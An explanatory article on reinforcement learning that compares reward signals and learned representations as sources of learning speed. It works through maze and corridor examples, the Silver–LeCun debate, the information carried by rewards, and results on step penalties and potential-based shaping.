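# Reward signals or representation discovery: what drives learning speed in general-purpose agents

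## What do reward, representation and learning speed mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent may be a program playing chess, a robot arm sorting parts or a language model writing a proof. It acts, its surroundings change, and at some point it receives a reward signal, a number indicating how good the outcome was. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over the long run.

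Agents differ widely in how much practice they need, for two broad reasons. An agent may learn quickly because its reward carries a lot of information, for instance by grading every move and not just the final result, or because it has a good representation, which is the internal description of a situation that it computes from its observations and uses to make decisions. These explanations are hard to separate because in most agents the reward also helps build the representation.

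### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, reduce the problem to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$, which describes the current situation, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. In a maze with a locked door, it must therefore include both the agent's position and whether the agent has the key, because the right move from a given position can depend on the key.

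A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The agent looks for a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible, where the return adds up all future rewards and shrinks the distant ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step from now adds about 0.39 to the return. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. An action-value function gives the return it can expect if it first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy.

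The reward specification is the choice of which events earn reward and how much. For a maze, Sutton and Barto mention a reward of −1 for every step before escape. They also set an exercise in which a robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and fails to improve because a route of ten steps and a route of ten thousand both have a return of 1. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 fixes this by giving later escapes a lower return. The +1 at the exit is a sparse reward, which arrives only on a rare event. A dense reward also reflects partial progress, for example by rewarding each step that shortens the remaining path. The −1 per step falls between the two, because it arrives constantly but is the same everywhere in the maze, so it does not distinguish a step towards the exit from a step away from it.

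Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, shows how reward turns into behaviour. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects a single entry:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between a newer estimate and the old entry. The newer estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

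Suppose the exit pays 1, every entry starts at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Until the agent first reaches the exit, the bracketed term is always 0, so the table does not change. On the first escape, the entry for the final step rises to 0.5. On the next escape by the same route, the entry one step earlier rises to 0.225 and the final one to 0.75. Value spreads back through the maze one cell per run, so on a ten-step route the opening move has no value until the tenth success. Variants that update several steps at once speed this up. The table converges on the optimal values if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink suitably, but this guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

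### One maze as pixels and as a map

In a maze of 100 cells with four possible moves in each, an agent that knows its position on a map has a table of 400 entries. If the agent sees a camera picture instead, and each cell has its own unchanging picture, the table still has 400 entries and the agent loses nothing. But pictures vary. If ten irrelevant details, such as a lamp being on or off, change independently, each cell has 1,024 possible pictures and the table grows to 409,600 entries. What the agent learns in a cell with the lamp on then doesn't help it in the same cell with the lamp off.

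*Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022) describes this arrangement as a block Markov decision process, in which there are many observations but each belongs to exactly one underlying state. The agent's encoder computes the representation, $z_t = \phi(o_t)$, from the observation $o_t$. In the maze, a good encoder gives all 1,024 pictures of a cell the same representation. Where two corridors look identical, a single picture is not enough to determine which one the agent is in, so the encoder needs a sequence of recent observations as input.

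The price of a bad description has a known form. *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* sets out the standard lower bound for an agent that must estimate every action value to within an error $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the worst case the number of observed steps grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

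where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Multiply the states by 1,024 and the bound goes up by the same factor. A neural network does not pay that price literally, since it generalises between similar pictures, but it still has to find out from data which differences between pictures matter.

The smallest description is also not always the best. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) write that surplus information slows learning, while missing information can keep the agent from ever reaching the optimal policy. In the maze with the key, map position alone would leave out information the agent needs. They also write that situations close together in the representation should have similar values. Map coordinates can fail this condition too, since two cells on either side of a wall have similar coordinates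 even if one is two steps from the exit and the other is forty. Whether one representation is better than another therefore depends on the tasks the agent will face.

### Sample efficiency and what to count

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) defines sample efficiency as the amount of data a learning system needs to reach a chosen level of performance. For an agent, data means interaction with the environment, measured in steps, episodes or hours of play.

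Sample efficiency depends on the performance level chosen as the target. For example, one agent might escape from 80% of mazes after 1,000 episodes but never exceed 85%, while another needs 5,000 episodes to reach 80% but ends at 99%. The first is more sample-efficient for a target of 80%, but only the second reaches 95%. Final performance is a separate quantity, and a full comparison needs the whole learning curve. Some benchmarks instead fix the amount of experience and compare scores. Atari 100k, a widely used set of video games, gives each agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play.

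The amount of computation an agent uses is separate from the amount of interaction it needs. An agent can store each step and learn from it hundreds of times, or it can practise inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from its actions. Both methods reduce real interaction but use more computation. How much that reduction matters depends on the purpose. In a comment on Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes discusses AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. He writes that even if only 100 of those games had required the real rules and the rest had taken place "in its head", he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about the system. An engineer whose robot breaks when it falls would care mostly about the number of real trials. The practical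 answer is to count real interaction as samples and imagined interaction as computation, and to report both.

Earlier learning is harder to account for. Knoche gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about thirty hours. He argues that the teenager is adapting a system that has already had nearly two decades of training in seeing, moving and predicting what other people do, whereas a neural network with random starting weights has to learn all of that along with driving. He concludes that sample efficiency is poorly defined until one states what the learner knew beforehand. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) counts the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience and still finds the total at least a thousand times smaller than the driving data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. He adds that AI models still need vast numbers of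 examples for each new skill even after pretraining. This last comparison is cleaner because it leaves out prior learning on both sides, but the two still start from different points. A slow learner might have a poor representation or a poor learning rule, and one cannot tell which from the number of examples alone.

Botvinick and colleagues describe episodic reinforcement learning, in which the agent stores past situations and, when it meets a new one, picks the action that worked best in the most similar of them. A single experience can change its behaviour at once. But the agent judges similarity by closeness in its representation, which it learned slowly from a great deal of earlier experience. Counting experience only from the start of this fast learning makes the agent look far more efficient than counting from the beginning.

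When an agent has learned something beforehand, we therefore need two figures: the number of steps it takes once the task reward is available, and the total including reward-free pretraining, a period of learning before any task reward is available. If one period of pretraining serves fifty later tasks, it is reasonable to divide its steps among them, but if it serves only one, the agent may have saved nothing. Recorded data should be reported too. According to Knoche, Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, learned to obtain diamonds using 2,500 hours of recorded human play and no live interaction.

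### Rewards, goal states and self-supervised losses

As Botteghi and colleagues note, a reward measures how good a decision was without indicating what the best decision would have been, so the agent has to try alternatives to find out. Two other kinds of training information often replace rewards.

A goal state is a description of a situation to bring about, such as a particular cell of the maze or a photograph of the exit. A programmer can convert it into a reward by giving the agent 1 whenever the current state matches the description. But the description contains information that the reward lacks, because the agent can compare it with its current situation before it has ever succeeded.

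A self-supervised loss is a training objective built from the observations themselves, such as the error in predicting the next picture. It is available at every step, whether or not the agent reaches the exit, and it corrects the network directly. But it doesn't express a preference for any outcome, so an agent that predicts every corridor perfectly still has no reason to leave the maze. Prediction error can serve either as a loss, which the network is trained to reduce, or as an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself and receives for visiting places where the error is large.

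None of these has to match what the designer wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the designer, who has a purpose in mind, from the agent, which receives a learning signal. The signal that best serves the purpose may differ from the one that defines it. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey of exploration and curiosity, describes the "optimal reward problem", which Sorg and colleagues posed in 2010: an agent with limited reasoning ability can do better at a task by maximising some reward other than the task's own. For example, an agent that looks only three moves ahead gets no guidance from an exit ten moves away, but a bonus for entering new corridors might lead it there. *IncentRL* (2026) warns that reward shaping, which adds reward to speed up learning, can change what the agent is optimising as well as guide its behaviour.

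A "fixed goal" is an objective that stays the same throughout learning. The phrase can describe the training process or the finished agent. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in training whenever it reaches the cell written on a card, and each episode brings a new card. The training objective never changes, but the finished agent's destination changes with the card.

### The three jobs of a reward

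In an ordinary agent the reward does three jobs at once, and "reward drives learning" is a different claim about each.

The reward determines which experience the agent collects. With discounting, the shortest route is optimal under both maze rewards, but the two produce quite different data during learning. If the table starts at 0, a reward of −1 per step makes every action the agent has tried look worse than those it has not, which pushes it into unexplored corridors. With the +1 at the exit, the agent wanders at random until it happens to get out.

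Reward also shapes the representation. When a neural network replaces the table, the error in the Q-learning bracket passes back through the network as a gradient, a set of small weight changes that would reduce the error. Some of those weights belong to the encoder. Before the first escape, these gradients contain no information about where the exit is. Echchahed and Castro separate two design choices: whether the encoder learns jointly with the policy or independently of it, and whether task reward influences the encoder at all. An encoder can learn independently of the policy and still learn from reward, for instance by predicting it.

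Finally, reward selects the behaviour that the agent keeps. Even an agent with a perfect map and a full record of every corridor needs a reward to single out one exit from the others. Reward also affects learning speed. A reward that grades progress gives most table entries a useful correction straight away, while corrections from the sparse reward have to spread back from the exit.

Swapping one reward for another changes all three jobs, so if the agent then learns faster, it is unclear which change was responsible. Adding a self-supervised loss to the encoder has the same problem, because an agent with a better encoder behaves differently and so collects different data. A fair test changes one job and holds the others fixed.

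| Job of the reward | What "reward drives learning" asserts | What to change | What to hold still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting experience | The agent meets useful situations sooner | The reward that steers exploration | The encoder, and the task reward that trains the final policy |
| Shaping the representation | Reward gradients build a better encoder | The encoder's training signal | The stored experience, and the task reward that trains the policy |
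| Selecting behaviour | Reward picks out good behaviour from fewer examples | The rewards attached to the stored experience | The experience itself, and the encoder |

Such tests are possible because some algorithms, called off-policy, can learn from behaviour other than their own. Singh and colleagues note that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can, at least in principle, separate exploration from control, whereas on-policy algorithms, which learn strictly from the policy they are executing, cannot. A researcher can therefore give two off-policy agents the same stored experience and vary only how each builds its encoder.

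Stored experience also has limits. If it includes no attempts at the left-hand corridor, no encoder or reward can correct the value estimates there, and a method that is better at exploring cannot benefit from that advantage. If an earlier agent collected the data while pursuing reward, the data will contain many successful escapes, so an encoder trained on it without rewards still benefits from the reward that guided the earlier agent.

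## Why do researchers disagree about where learning speed comes from?

David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that agents learn mostly by predicting what they observe and that reward contributes little. They disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Silver and Sutton write mainly about what an agent should maximise, while LeCun writes mainly about which data should set most of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

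### The case for reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that "rich environments typically demand a variety of abilities in the service of maximising reward". Its example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, the agent has to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides and persuade people to help, and it might eventually found a company. The training process has one fixed goal, the reward, but the finished agent pursues many subgoals. The paper suggests that the exact choice of reward matters little if the world is complicated enough. Its main evidence is AlphaZero, whose reward was 0 until the last move of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

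They also argue that the world contains far more than an agent can store, so what is worth storing depends on what the agent is trying to do. For instance, how serious a mistake it is to misclassify a crocodile depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming. They add that prediction alone gives an agent no principle for choosing actions.

Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee on sample efficiency, and they say the rate at which abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into it. They answer the objection that reward is "too impoverished" to learn from by saying that an agent can use other signals as well. In their account, a value function gives the agent predictions to learn from before the reward arrives, a world model learns from observations, and watching other agents can speed up learning further. The value function is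 the weakest of these replies, because it only spreads the information in a reward back to earlier states and so adds nothing before the first success. World models and other agents do supply new information, and that information comes from observations, which is much of what LeCun says.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, shift the argument from games to the real world. They write that systems trained on human data are running out of useful data and cannot discover what humans don't yet know. They argue that agents should instead learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences, such as an exam result or a resting heart rate, rather than a human's judgment of the action beforehand. They repeat that a single reward may be sufficient, but they also sketch a reward function that changes with the user's goal. For example, if the user asks for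 help learning Spanish, exam scores could become the reward. Their agent also has a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including future rewards.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reward can take a system beyond its human data, but much weaker evidence about learning speed, since the program needed a thousand times as many proofs of its own as it had been given.

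Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the most direct attempt to act on this position. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The British government investor Sovereign AI (2026) announced in April that it was backing the company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September the company was worth $5 billion and planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

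Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they set out a "big world hypothesis", in which the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must constantly update its approximations of it. If they are right, pretraining can't produce a finished representation. The hypothesis doesn't show that reward should drive the updates, since an agent can also keep learning from its prediction errors.

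### The case for prediction

LeCun's best-known argument compares learning to a cake. On a slide from a colloquium talk, LeCun (2022) estimated how much information each kind of training provides per example. Self-supervised learning is the cake itself and provides millions of bits. Supervised learning, in which a model predicts labels that people supply, is the icing and provides 10 to 10,000 bits. "Pure" reinforcement learning is the cherry and provides "a few bits for some samples".

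A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, LeCun says a typical label carries a little under 10 bits, enough to pick one category out of a thousand. This affects learning speed because a large network has many parameters to set. Synced (2019) quotes him as saying that the number of samples a large system needs "depends on the amount of information we ask it to predict". If each trial yields a fraction of a bit, the system needs an enormous number of trials.

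LeCun's (2022) paper on autonomous machine intelligence adds a second argument. In most reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the formula for its reward, so it can find out which changes would help only by trying them. A robot arm with seven joints would need many slightly different trials to work out which joints should have moved differently. If the arm has an accurate world model and knows its cost (a negative reward) as a formula, such as the distance between hand and cup, it can calculate before moving how a change at each joint would alter the cost.

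LeCun's proposed agent has goals in the form of built-in costs, and it plans actions that keep them low. But he disputes that reward should train most of the network. Nearly all the parameters in his design belong to the perception system and the world model, which learn by predicting observations. He concludes that reward "plays a relatively minor role in this scenario". He accepts that reinforcement learning could be far more sample-efficient with a world model than without one, but says that reward is not enough if the model is trained by predicting the state of the world.

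He was still making this case two years later, when he wrote on a lecture slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) that reinforcement learning "requires insane amounts of trials". By 2026 he was mainly criticizing language models. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports a talk he gave in June about his company, AMI Labs, which had raised $1.03 billion to build world models. He called improving language models "kind of a slow way" to human-level AI. He argued that data from cameras and robots is messier and harder to predict than text and needs a different method, though he did not expect quick results.

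### Counting the bits in one episode

The reward half of LeCun's comparison has an exact form. If an agent passes a test with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.5$ this is 1 bit, the most that a pass/fail reward can carry. At $p = 0.1$ it is about 0.47, and at $p = 0.01$ about 0.08. The average hides a large difference between the two outcomes. At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.014, because the failure was almost certain anyway. An agent that fails 99 times in 100 gets most of its information from the one success. The count falls again as the agent masters the task, so a 99% success rate also yields only 0.08 bits per attempt.

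If an agent sees a greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels at each step, with 256 possible shades per pixel, each picture takes up 56,448 bits, and an episode of 100 steps contains about 5.6 million bits of observations. That is roughly 70 million times as many bits as the episode's reward provides if the agent succeeds 1% of the time.

This ratio greatly exaggerates what the agent can learn from the pictures, because pixels are mostly redundant. We can make a better estimate using the maze from the previous section, which has 100 cells and ten irrelevant details such as lamps. Once the agent can recognise every picture, each one carries at most 16.6 bits, with 6.6 for the cell and 10 for the irrelevant details. If those details change at random at every step, they account for 1,000 of the 1,660 bits in a 100-step episode.

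Only a small amount of information is worth learning. If the cells form a ten-by-ten square, a wall might stand between neighbouring cells in 180 places, so the layout takes at most 180 bits. The agent can learn all of it by walking around without any reward. It then needs to know where the exit is, and if the exit looks like any other cell, the agent can learn its location only from reward. Identifying one cell out of 100 takes 6.6 bits.

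By this count, observations supply about 96% of what the agent needs to know and reward supplies the rest. LeCun is right about the proportions, but Silver and colleagues are also right that the agent cannot do without the remaining 4%. A good representation also makes a sparse reward less of a handicap. An agent with the complete map can visit every cell in at most 198 moves, because it never needs to walk any corridor more than twice, and once it has found the exit it can plan a route from anywhere. The Q-learning agent, which had no map, needed ten escapes before it had learned any value for its first move.

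One problem with using the bit count to judge reward in general is that the low figure comes from how the reward was specified. A reward that shows after every step whether the agent has moved closer to the exit can carry up to 1 bit per step, or 100 bits in a 100-step episode. That is far more than a pass/fail result carries, but the designer must already know where the exit is.

The other, more serious problem is that bits measure how unpredictable something is, which has no necessary connection with how useful it is. The randomly switching lamps account for most of the information in the maze but are useless to the agent. LeCun's answer is to have the system predict a representation of the next observation instead of the raw picture, after an encoder has removed irrelevant detail. That would probably deal with the lamps, since nothing can predict them. But a clock on the wall is perfectly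 predictable and just as irrelevant, and there is no obvious reason why an encoder that learns only from prediction would drop it. Reward does provide a reason, as Silver and colleagues argue. How much this matters in practice depends on how much spare capacity the agent has and how many predictable but irrelevant details its environment contains.

### Learning from a few clean bits

If only the number of bits in the training signal mattered, a worked solution should always teach a system more than a mark of right or wrong. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word.

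Morris and colleagues accept that rewards carry little information. If a model makes $k$ attempts at a problem, the rewards carry at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits, where $H(R)$ is the information in one reward, so four pass/fail attempts carry no more than 4 bits. A worked solution contains much more, but it doesn't show which parts matter, so the model has to learn the phrasing and layout along with the reasoning. With reward, only the features of an answer that lead to success correlate with high scores, so over many fresh attempts the useful differences add up and the irrelevant ones cancel out. Morris and colleagues therefore predicted that reinforcement learning would need to change far less of the model than training on worked solutions.

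To find out, they had to make very small changes to a very large network. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $\Delta W$:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ and identify the directions in which the layer has its strongest effects. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

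The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model went through 7,500 training problems three times, making four attempts at each problem on every pass. It earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one. The researchers tried seven learning rates for each size of update and averaged the results over three runs.

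| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Each attempt's reward carried at most one bit, but the 90,000 attempts could still have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than the 208 bits (26 bytes) that the update's 13 numbers can hold.

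The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, a baseline from earlier work puts the same untrained model at 88.2%, and a 13-parameter update raises that to only 91.8%. Results on harder problems give firmer support. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 196-parameter update achieved 87% of the average improvement from training the entire model.

These results undermine the argument that reward teaches little because it carries few bits, but they don't show that reward makes learning faster. Morris and colleagues measured how many parameters had to change, not how many samples the model needed. Their reinforcement learning runs used twelve attempts per problem and an automatic checker. Supervised fine-tuning also worked well once it could change a million parameters or more. The comparison also varied both the training method and the source of the text, because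 the model had not written the worked solutions itself. They note that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

The experiment also started from a model that had already learned from a huge amount of text. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and that training only had to change its style, for example by encouraging longer answers. Consistent with this, larger models needed smaller updates, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. LeCun could accept all of this, since on this account the model gained most of its knowledge through prediction and reinforcement learning only adjusted 13 parameters.

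### What each position predicts

"Reward is enough" and "reward carries few bits" can both be true, so researchers must turn them into claims about learning speed to test one against the other. Neither side has published such forecasts, but their arguments imply different results when researchers change one factor at a time.

| Experiment | If reward sets the pace | If representation sets the pace |
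|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder by prediction alone and use reward only for the policy | Learning slows down, especially where many details are predictable but irrelevant | Learning is at least as fast |
| Give the agent a good encoder, then replace its sparse reward with a dense one | The dense reward still brings a large gain | The gain is small, because the encoder has already removed most of the difficulty |
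| Let the agent explore without reward before it starts a task | It saves few steps on the task | It saves many steps, and the same exploration helps with later tasks |
| Train several language models with the same reward, then one model with several rewards, including random ones | Results depend mostly on the reward | Results depend mostly on the base model |

The second experiment needs care because a dense reward also changes where the agent goes. If the reward helps only by leading the agent to its first success, better exploration might have the same effect. Some researchers go further and argue that any fixed goal in training hinders discovery.

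Ineffable Intelligence will eventually provide its own evidence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a system with "No pre-training. No imitation." that learns only from the consequences of its actions. If such a system became broadly capable, that would strongly support the claim that reward is sufficient. It would show little about learning speed unless the company also reported how much experience the system had needed, since a simulated world can provide almost any amount of practice. The Decoder reports that world models are central to Silver's plans, so researchers would also need to know whether the world model had learned mainly from rewards or, as LeCun would expect, from predicting observations.

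## How much does the choice of reward change learning speed?

A designer can usually reward the same behaviour in several ways. The two maze rewards from the first section, a discounted +1 at the exit and −1 per step, lead to the same final behaviour, but learning it can take thousands of times as many steps with one reward as with the other.

### A penalty for every step

Early theoretical results suggested that an agent without prior knowledge may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of its environment. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proved that a simple change to the task or to the agent's starting values makes learning manageable. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) restates the result for Q-learning with a table of values that start at zero. If the agent gets +1 at the goal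 and 0 elsewhere, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If it gets −1 per step, it needs at most on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states.

Imagine a corridor with 20 doors and two levers at each door. One lever opens the door and the other sends the agent back to the start, so the agent has to choose correctly 20 times in a row. If the only reward is +1 behind the last door, every entry in the table stays at zero until the first success, and the agent pulls levers at random. Let $E_n$ be the average number of steps it takes to get through $n$ doors in a row. The agent first has to pass $n-1$ doors and then pull one more lever, which half the time sends it back to the beginning:

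$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2 = 2^{n+1} - 2$$

For 20 doors this comes to 2,097,150 steps. The agent learns only about the last lever from its first success, so its second success takes another 1,048,575 steps on average.

In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe the version with the penalty. The agent always takes the action with the highest entry, then replaces that entry with −1 plus the highest entry in the state where it lands. Without discounting, an entry of −7 means that the goal seems to be seven steps away. Starting with a table of zeros therefore means assuming that every action leads to the goal without penalty, and experience then lowers the entries.

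Suppose the agent is unlucky and picks the wrong lever whenever two entries are equal. At the first door it pulls the wrong lever, whose entry falls to −1. The right lever is still at 0, so the agent pulls it next, and its entry also falls to −1. At the second door the wrong lever sends the agent back to the start, where the best entry is −1, so this lever's entry becomes −2. Both entries at the first door are still −1, so the agent pulls the wrong lever again, which lowers that entry to −2, and then the right one. At the second door the wrong lever is now at −2 and the untried lever is at 0, so the agent pulls the untried one and reaches the third door on its sixth pull. Revisiting familiar doors keeps lowering their entries, so the agent cannot stay among them for long.

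The agent gets through the last door within 651 steps, even in the worst case. No entry in the table can fall below the negative of the true number of steps to the goal. That number is 21 for each wrong lever (one step back to the start and 20 forward) and between 1 and 20 for the right ones, which adds up to 630. The sum of all the entries minus the highest entry at the agent's current door starts at 0, cannot end below −630 and drops by exactly 1 each time the agent moves to a different door. The agent therefore changes doors at most 630 times. Its only other moves are wrong pulls at the first door, and there can be at most 21 of those.

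By the bit count in the previous section, a penalty of −1 at every step carries 0 bits until the agent reaches the goal, just like a reward of 0 at every step, because both are perfectly predictable. Yet the penalty speeds up learning by a factor of more than 3,000, purely by changing which experience the agent collects.

An agent can get the same benefit from a map. Koenig and Simmons mention other researchers' strategy, in which the agent remembers where each action led, goes to the nearest state with an untried action and tries it. In the corridor, this agent pulls each wrong lever once, which takes 210 steps including the walks back, and then passes all 20 doors. It needs at most 230 steps and no reward before the end. The exponential number of steps therefore comes from combining a sparse reward with random exploration, and either a different reward or a map avoids it.

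Learning a map as well as using a penalty helps in some environments but not in others. Koenig and Simmons show that in one family of environments with $n$ states, the penalised table learner can need $(n^3 - 3n^2 - n + 3)/16$ steps, while an agent that also learns a map needs at most $(3n^2 + 12n - 23)/8$. With 101 states, that is 62,475 steps against 3,974. In another family, every algorithm without prior knowledge can need $(n^3 - n)/6$ steps. A map doesn't help there because the agent can plan only through the parts it has already explored.

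These bounds apply to environments where an action always has the same effect, and to agents that keep a separate entry for each action. An agent that uses a neural network has no separate entries, so lowering its estimate for an action it has tried may also lower its estimates for similar untried actions and weaken its incentive to explore them.

### What makes one correct reward faster than another

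The step penalty is one of many rewards that lead to the right behaviour. To compare such rewards, Sowerby and colleagues used a small textbook grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where one move in five slips sideways. They generated about 10 million rewards by giving each cell a random value between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with each of these and counted the steps at which the action with the highest value in the table was the intended one. All 5,000 rewards lead to the same policy in the end, but the agent learned it considerably faster with some than with others.

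Sowerby and colleagues propose two properties that might explain the differences. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. The subjective discount is the lowest discount rate at which the reward still produces the intended policy. When it is low, the agent needs to look only a few steps ahead to identify the right action. In the grid, rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning.

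The researchers then wrote a program that searches for rewards with a large action gap and a low subjective discount. With the usual textbook reward for the grid (−0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 in the lava), the agent favoured the intended action on 83,666 of 100,000 steps. With the program's reward, it did so on 88,364 steps, making 29% fewer mistakes. This gain is useful but far smaller than the corridor's, probably because the textbook reward already includes a step penalty.

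Their other test environment is a chain of 60 states in which the agent must walk from one end to the other, with a discount rate of 0.95. In the state farthest from the goal, discounting shrinks a goal reward of 1 to about 0.05. Wasting a step there reduces that value by another 5%, so the action gap is only 0.0024. The gap is 0.0485 with a step penalty instead, and 0.0509 with both rewards. Consistent with these gaps, the agent learned at similar speeds with the penalty and with the combination, and more slowly with the goal reward alone.

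Rewards for intermediate steps had mixed effects. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state and gave −0.7 for reaching one, −1 for any other step and +1 at the end. The agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. This may be because walking forward averages −0.9 per step, whereas stepping on and off a subgoal averages −0.85, so only the distant end of the chain makes it worthwhile to move on. When the program chose subgoal rewards that rose gradually towards the goal, the agent learned much faster than with the constant ones. Results with fully dense rewards also varied. One from the program worked well, while another with an action gap near zero did much worse.

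### Reward shaping and starting values

In the chain, badly chosen subgoal rewards only slowed the agent down, but extra rewards can also change what it ends up doing. If an agent gets +1 for each step towards the exit and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect reward forever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds the following reward to every move from $s$ to $s'$:

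$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the exit is 0, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whichever route the agent takes. If the agent never gets out, the first term on the right goes to 0, so the total is the same. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the agent learn the wrong policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

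Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning this kind of shaping does nothing that different starting values could not do. He compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has $\Phi(s)$ added to every starting entry for state $s$. Suppose both have had the same experience so far, and the second agent's entries are still higher by exactly $\Phi(s)$. After the next step, the first agent corrects its entry in proportion to the error

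$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and the second in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

These are equal because $\Phi(s')$ does not depend on the action and can move outside the maximum. Both entries change by the same amount, so the difference between the tables never changes. In each state, that difference is the same for every action, so both agents rank the actions in the same order. They therefore behave identically as long as they choose by comparing entries, as nearly all agents in practice do.

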